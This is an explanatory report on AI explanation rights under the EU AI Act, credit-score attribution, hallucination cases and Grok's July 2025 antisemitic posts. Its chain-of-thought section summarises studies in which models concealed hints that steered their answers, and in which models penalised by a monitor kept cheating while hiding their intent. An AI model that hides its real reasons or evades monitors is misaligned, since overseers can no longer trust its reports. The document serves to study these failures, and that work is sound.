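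Article 86's start date is hard to determine, but on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Act began to apply generally on that day, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not change that date. The European Union postponed most of Chapter III to 2 December 2027, including the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

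A bank could reply that the rule classifying its scoring model as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Article 111, also amended, exempts systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. On that reading, an old scoring model might stay outside Article 86 for years. The argument is reasonable, and official guidance or a court will have to settle it.

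BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, has asked for such guidance. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, and that deployers should explain their decisions without waiting for a request. The first point is persuasive, since the two laws use similar words for a similar purpose. The second goes beyond the article's text, which gives people a right to obtain an explanation but does not oblige deployers to volunteer one.

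### How to explain a credit score

A lender using a simple predictive model can meet any of these standards with arithmetic. Suppose a score starts at 640, adds 0.5 points for each month of credit history and subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of card utilisation, the share of a credit limit that the customer is using. The average applicant has 80 months of history and 40% utilisation, and so scores 600. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 540.

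An applicant with 20 months of history and 70% utilisation scores 510. Each feature's contribution is its weight times her distance from the average.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of credit history | 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 × (20 − 80) = −30 |
| Card utilisation (%) | −2 | 70 | 40 | −2 × (70 − 40) = −60 |

The contributions add up to −90, the gap between her score and the average. Utilisation is the main reason for the refusal. The lender can also give the kind of answer the CJEU suggested, by telling her that with the same history, she would have passed if her utilisation had been 55% or lower.

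Even here, the main reason depends on the comparison. The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the people who scored about 540 had, on average, 100 months of history and 75% utilisation, so that a long record made up for heavy borrowing. Compared with them, the applicant's short history contributes −40 and her utilisation contributes +10. The main reason is now her credit history, although neither her application nor the model has changed. Each reason is correct for its comparison, so a careful lender would tell her which comparison it had made.

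### Shapley values

Many scoring models are not linear. Suppose the lender's new model deducts another 40 points when an applicant has both less than 24 months of history and more than 60% utilisation. The applicant now scores 470, and the extra deduction cannot be attributed to either feature alone.

Shapley values are a way to estimate how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a group's winnings among players who had contributed jointly. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised their use in machine learning with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method. The idea is to start with the average applicant, switch features to the real applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. Because the order of the switches affects the size of each change,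 the method averages over every possible order.

With two features there are two orders. If history changes first, the score falls from 600 to 570, and then utilisation takes it down to 470, a drop of 100. If utilisation changes first, the score falls by 60 to 540, and history then takes off the remaining 70. History's average contribution is (−30 − 70) / 2 = −50, and utilisation's is (−100 − 60) / 2 = −80. Together they make −130, the whole gap. In general, for a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

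φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *i*, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and *v(S)* is the model's score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The factorial term is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. For a linear model scored against the average applicant, the formula gives the same contributions as the table above.

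The method is fair in a precise sense, since the contributions always add up to the gap and two features with identical effects receive identical shares. But the number of sets doubles with every feature. Twenty features produce over a million sets, so software usually has to sample them or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

A more serious problem is how to fill in the features outside *S*. Using averages can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history, for whom the model's output means very little. The alternative is to use values typical of people who share the known features, but then a feature the model never uses can receive a contribution. If people in the applicant's district tend to have high utilisation, her district appears to lower her score even though the model ignores it. A refusal letter that cited her district would give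 a false reason. *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses both difficulties.

Shapley values are also easy to misread as advice. If the applicant brought her utilisation down to the average, she would gain 100 points, even though utilisation's Shapley value is −80, because she would also avoid the extra deduction. To find out what would have changed the decision, the lender has to rerun the model with different inputs.

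A dishonest lender could exploit the artificial applicants too. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial data that explanation tools generate. The tools often attributed its decisions to an unrelated feature. Regulators who doubt an explanation therefore have good reason to examine the model itself.

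In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models simple enough to understand directly. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records, these models are often about as accurate as complex ones. A lender that uses one can calculate the exact reasons for its decisions and has much less to defend in court.

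### When the model writes its own reasons

None of this works well for a foundation model. If a bank gives a language model an applicant's bank statements and covering letter, the input is thousands of words, with no short list of features to score. Analysts can calculate Shapley values for individual words, but deleting words leaves broken sentences, and the meaning of "not" depends on the words around it. A list of the 400 most influential words would help CK no more than the formula would.

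The bank can instead prompt the model to explain its decision, and it will get a fluent answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its decision, and researchers have spent several years testing whether it is.

Early results were discouraging. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could base answers on superficial cues in the prompt and then rationalise those answers. In one of their tests, the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues tested the written reasoning more directly by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases the written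 steps probably did not determine it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint in the prompt. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or file metadata containing the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

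The same study trained models in settings that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some wrote elaborate justifications for the wrong answer.

The researchers planted a hint that a model could use without working anything out, and counted only the cases where the model used it, so these percentages don't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. A hint is still a fair stand-in for the influences that worry a bank, such as an applicant's name or postcode, which could also tip a decision without appearing in the reasons. The neutral justifications in the résumé experiments fit this pattern.

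*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models consistently answered yes to both and supported each answer with a different argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did badly with planted hints, so a single "faithfulness score" would mislead a buyer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review of this research, reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, meaning how far a reader can rely on the text to reveal what matters, because a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor.

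Written reasoning appears to be more revealing on hard tasks. The evaluation group METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them in writing, and the models then almost always showed that they were using them. Written reasoning may therefore be useful for catching a model carrying out an elaborate plan, but a poor way to find out whether a postcode swayed a loan decision, because that takes no working out.

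Training can also make the reasoning less honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it planning, in its written reasoning, to cheat on coding tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had mistakenly done something similar in one training run, applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

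A bank could make the same mistake without training a frontier model. Its compliance staff might reject every draft refusal that gives an improper reason, and the bank might then fine-tune the model on the drafts they approved. The model may learn to write better reasons while still making the same decisions, in which case the staff would see fewer problems each month.

### Looking inside the model

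Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output by studying its internal calculations rather than relying on the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could show that this explanation was wrong because they had traced the calculation independently.

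"Actually applied" seems to require this kind of evidence, but it was hard to produce. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The tools have improved since then. Still, a loan file is far longer than an addition problem, and the applicant needs a few sentences she can check against her own records.

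A deployer's options depend on its access to the model. With an open model, its engineers can test whether the internal activations encode race or age, and can edit them, as Karvonen and Marks did to reduce hiring bias. These methods can show that a factor influences the model's output, which is useful for an audit, but they don't produce a full list of reasons for one refusal. A bank that rents a closed model can't inspect its activations and has to rely on the developer.

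The bank can still rerun the application with one detail changed. If the model refuses an applicant at 70% utilisation and approves her at 55%, with everything else unchanged, the bank has evidence that utilisation affected the decision, without relying on the model's explanation. This closely resembles the CJEU's suggestion. The bank should run each version several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Even then, it will learn only about the changes it tries.

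For now, the safest design is probably one that keeps the foundation model out of the decision. That model can read the statements and fill in fixed fields, such as monthly income and missed payments, which a simple scoring model then uses. The bank can calculate exactly how much each field contributed to the score, and the applicant can dispute a wrong entry. Banks have a strong incentive to work this way because the CJEU has refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

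### Can outcome tests replace explanations?

Some philosophers and engineers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanisms nobody understood, because trials showed they worked. By the same logic, a lender should prove that its model predicts repayment accurately and treats groups fairly, and worry less about why it works. This is largely right for bias, as the résumé experiments showed.

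CK's problem was different. Suppose tests showed that 95% of a model's refusals were correct. Out of 1,000 people refused, 50 would still have been refused wrongly, and the tests would not identify them. One of them might have someone else's debt on her file. She is the person most likely to spot the error, but only if the lender tells her that the debt counted against her. And since refused applicants leave no repayment record, the lender can't be sure the 95% figure is right.

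Another objection is that people don't know their own reasons either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. A loan officer's stated reasons may be no more faithful than a model's chain of thought.

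That is a fair point against trusting loan officers, but it doesn't justify a lower standard for models. Before it writes to the customer, a bank can rerun a model on the same application with one figure changed, as many times as it likes, which it can't do with an officer, who would remember the application.

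## Hallucination: Air Canada's chatbot and the invented refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot incorrectly stated that a customer who had already travelled could still "submit your ticket for a reduced bereavement rate" within 90 days of the date of issue. The policy on Air Canada's bereavement page did not allow customers to claim the discount after the trip.

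### What the tribunal decided

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, for just over C$1,600 in all. An Air Canada agent had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page.

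Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

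Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that the right answer was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

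Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what the flights cost and what they would have cost with the discount. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Although this is one of the best-known legal cases about hallucination, it isn't clear that the chatbot used a foundation model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have followed a script into which an employee had typed the wrong rule, which would make the error a clerical one.

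That would not have changed the result, since Rivers held the airline just as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for its ordinary web pages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a bank whose assistant misstates a fee. The customer would not have to wait for the bank and its developer to settle who was at fault.

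### Invented citations in court

Most people who receive a wrong answer from a chatbot never report it. Errors in court filings are more likely to be noticed, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cited cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), another dispute with an airline, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

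Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them written that year. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the count had tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

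The database mostly covers cases in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses every invented citation that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether models hallucinate more than before, because no one knows how many filings people now draft with AI. Wider use and more suspicious judges could account for the whole increase. The count does show that warnings have not been enough. Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

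### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the most influential recent explanation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces errors like this to two stages of training.

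The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text is true, the model can learn only what the text contains or what follows from a pattern in it. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can correctly spell a word it has rarely seen. But a person's birthday cannot be worked out from their name or job, so a model that has never read the date can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

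To estimate how often this will happen, the paper uses a method devised by Alan Turing, which estimates how much is missing from a sample by counting the items that appear only once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next mention will be of a birthday that hasn't appeared before is then roughly 20%. If users ask about the same mix of people, about a fifth of their questions will concern birthdays that the model never saw.

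The theorem for arbitrary facts like these holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *err* is the share of the model's responses that are false, *sr* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. With the figures above, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

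Birthdays are a special case of a more general result. Imagine a list of statements, half of them true and half false, which we sort using the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the number of false statements. Let *err_iiv* be the share that this method sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

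err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If the method gets 10% of the list wrong and false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly 20% of what the model generates will be false.

The model is fairly likely to generate any false statement that passes the test. If a true statement fails, the model has assigned it too little probability. Since probabilities add up to one, the missing probability must go to other statements, and in a calibrated model most of it goes to false ones because there are so many more of them.

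Some errors occur because a model is poor at a task, not because it lacks a fact. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering "two" or "three" across ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The argument also doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is a very limited language model. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are unavoidable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

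### Why later training doesn't stop it

Developers train a base model further to make it more helpful and accurate, and this second stage could teach it to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame models' continued guessing on the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong guess on such a test scores no worse than abstaining, so a model has the best chance of a top score if it always guesses.

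Their proposal is to penalise wrong answers and to put the penalty in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence the test requires. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives it as 2 in one place, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

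p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. At 90% confidence an answer is worth 0.6 points on average, and at 50% it costs a full point.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
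| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. Tests built specifically to catch hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues think a few more will achieve little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers too.

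### Objections

*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, for treating the training data as the only standard of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones, so a new and true statement can count as valid, though in practice someone still has to decide which statements are valid.

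The claim about benchmarks is less secure than the mathematics. The paper reviews scoring rules and shows that most tests reward guessing, but it does not show that this is why models guess. It includes no experiment in which a developer changed the rules and the model stopped. Leading models now differ enormously in how often they guess, although their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, so developers evidently have a good deal of choice in the matter.

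The scoring rule also depends on the model accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. Base models are often good at this. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less closely after reinforcement learning. A badly calibrated model might decline questions it could have answered and give confident wrong answers to others.

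Customers will also give up on an assistant that keeps declining to answer, so a developer whose model abstains more than its rivals' may lose them. The best reply to this commercial objection is that the right threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bank might accept a guess about which branch is likely to be quiet, but not about the deadline for withdrawing from a mortgage. Kalai and colleagues concede that no general benchmark can reflect the harm in every application, and settle for stating a threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary.

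Their idea has made some progress. In the latest version of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on the same factual questions.

### Why published rates differ so much

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51%, and called this a great improvement on the 92% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On other tests, good models have rates of only a few per cent. The rates differ this much because the tests ask different questions and count hallucinations differently.

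The lowest hallucination rates usually come from tests that give the model a document. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, asks models to summarise articles from a private collection, then uses a detector to check each summary against its article. Models that do well on its leaderboard have typically had rates of a few per cent. The task is easier than recalling a fact because the article contains everything the model needs. The detector is itself a model and makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, examines this weakness. Vectara has since moved to a harder set of articles, so its old and new rates aren't comparable.

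The highest rates come from difficult questions asked without a source document. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Models can decline to answer, and the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

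Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and 177 wrong, and declines 123. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 177/300, or 59%. But it gets only 17.7% of all the questions wrong, or about 20% (177/877) of the ones it answers. Someone who reads that a model "hallucinates 59% of the time" will probably think it is wrong far more often than it is.

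The rate can rise as a model improves. If the same model could correctly answer 100 of the questions it had declined, it would have 800 right, 177 wrong and 23 declined. It would make no more mistakes than before, but its hallucination rate would rise to 88.5%. The rate is useful for showing how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly, but it doesn't measure how often a user will receive a false answer.

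In late October 2026, the rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, lists rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate drops from 11% at high reasoning effort to 4% at medium effort.

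The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives a net score, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. For four leading models, the published figures imply roughly these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
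| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of the four models but also the worst hallucination rate. It answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer, it guesses more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon is almost never wrong, but it fails to give a full answer to about half the questions.

The best model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With the three-point penalty worked out above, Fable, Carbon and Argon would be nearly level, at 42 to 44 points, and Opus would drop to about 13. With a nine-point penalty, which corresponds to a 90% threshold, Argon would lead with about 30 and Fable would fall to about −29. These comparisons are rough, because a model prompted with the harsher penalty might abstain more. Still, a bank choosing a model for its assistant would learn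 more from this calculation than from any single hallucination rate.

### What retrieval can and can't fix

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can then take facts from those passages instead of relying on its training. If the search finds the one obituary that mentions a birthday, it no longer matters how rare that fact was in the training data.

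Some vendors promised lawyers, who were early customers, research tools free of hallucination. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested several in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated in 43%, so retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising suggested.

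The errors show where retrieval goes wrong. One tool explained abortion law using a standard from a real Supreme Court decision that the Court had since overruled. Checking that every cited case exists would not have caught this error. Another tool was asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the mistake and supplied reasons for her dissent.

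Those products date from 2024, and vendors have changed them since, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem continues. The Vectara researchers found in 2025 that models given the right document still frequently added unsupported claims or contradicted it, and the UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals case, in its discussion of legal tools that use retrieval. Newer tests are also stricter. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, AI agents carry out 120 tasks in 24 areas of law, and any work that contains a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

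Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search turns up nothing useful, a model that has learned never to abstain will answer anyway. A good source also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in the same reply that contradicted it.

A deployer can avoid relying on the model to generate the facts that matter most. When a bank customer asks about early repayment, ordinary software can fetch the fee from the contract and insert it into the reply, while the model writes the sentences around it. The bank then has to keep one database accurate, which it already knows how to do. This works only for questions the bank has anticipated, and customers use an assistant partly because they have questions it hasn't.

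### A new risk, or ordinary error?

Hallucination is arguably just inaccuracy in fluent form. In *Moffatt*, Rivers found a kind of negligence that courts understood long before chatbots, and would have decided the case the same way if the mistake had been on a web page. The mathematics also supports this view, since Kalai and colleagues derive false statements from the same kind of classification error that a loan-scoring model makes. Human staff also give customers wrong information, sometimes confidently.

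One argument for treating hallucination as a new risk is that its errors look researched. A made-up court decision comes with a name, a date and a page number, which normally show that someone looked it up. A wrong loan score has no such details. Lawyers have always misquoted cases, but they rarely invented whole ones by accident. Company surveys about "inaccuracy" tend not to separate these kinds of error, while risk catalogues often list hallucination separately.

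A company's liability for a false statement seems to be much the same whatever produced the statement, so the legal risk is mostly old, but foundation models change how a company has to control it. In February 2023 Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot followed a script, someone could correct one line and every later customer would see the right rule. With a foundation model, the next customer might phrase the question differently and get the old answer, so the airline would have to test many versions of the question and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions changed.

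## Toxicity: Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag it in a post to ask a question, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character.

### Sixteen hours on X

The best-known exchange started when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes what followed. Grok remarked on the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok replied "Adolf Hitler, no question". When another user asked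 why, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

Grok had also identified a woman in a video screenshot as the account's owner. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the woman seems to have no connection to the account. The false identification was a hallucination that linked the abuse to a real woman's image.

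On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user's message. Under the new line, Grok was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Many reports blamed this line for the antisemitic posts, and xAI removed it on 8 July.

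xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames other instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model accidentally added a set of old ones. Engineers ran experiments to find which lines caused the behaviour and settled on three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI explained, Grok followed the hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off.

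xAI had an obvious interest in blaming old code rather than a change that Musk had just advertised. The timing partly supports its account, because the published line had been in place for about two days before the worst posts appeared. But that line pushed Grok in much the same direction as the one about offending people, and it may have contributed.

xAI had a similar failure in May 2025, when Grok's replies about baseball and taxes included references to "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure helped in July, when a separate piece of software added the text.

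After the July posts, xAI deleted the old instructions, published the new system prompt and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

### Regulators and customers

The next day, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over different posts, after prosecutors identified about 50 that they said insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk or religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Such insults are a crime in Turkey, with sentences of up to four years.

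The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, moved more slowly. The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In September 2025 the Commission sent X questions that covered the antisemitic posts, IT-Online reports. It fined X €120 million that December, but for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By then users had caused a new scandal by getting Grok to undress real people in photographs.

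The commercial damage appears to have been limited. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI was celebrating a $200 million Pentagon contract six days after the posts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned the award in September (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government, left Grok out of a round of AI deals in August. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that a planned agreement had collapsed because of the posts, though the agency said it had made no final decision. The agency signed an agreement with xAI in September.

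### Where toxic output comes from

Language models learn from huge amounts of online text, some of it abusive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that this is why Grok's posts didn't surprise him. Grok's training data also included posts from X. A model can therefore write abuse without anyone teaching it to, and sometimes without being asked. Engadget notes that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that users had not prompted.

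A model's instructions determine how much of this material appears in its answers. Changing a system prompt alters a model's behaviour quickly, without retraining, the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025). *The New York Times* tested how far xAI's edits moved Grok's political answers. By 11 July, according to The Decoder's summary of the results, the answers had shifted to the right on more than half the questions, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A few sentences of instruction can evidently change a model's answers a great deal, though they don't erase what it learned in training.

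Users can also provoke toxic output, as they did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Grok's old instructions to match the tone of a thread made this easier, because any hateful post in the thread was in effect an instruction to reply in the same tone.

### The layers of protection

Developers can start by filtering the training text. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Google and DeepMind have reported removing text flagged by Perspective API, the toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. The tool's engineering lead told Tech Brew that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to clean data or test outputs (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). But a model needs to know about hatred to answer questions on the Holocaust or recognise a slur, so developers can't simply remove every hateful sentence.

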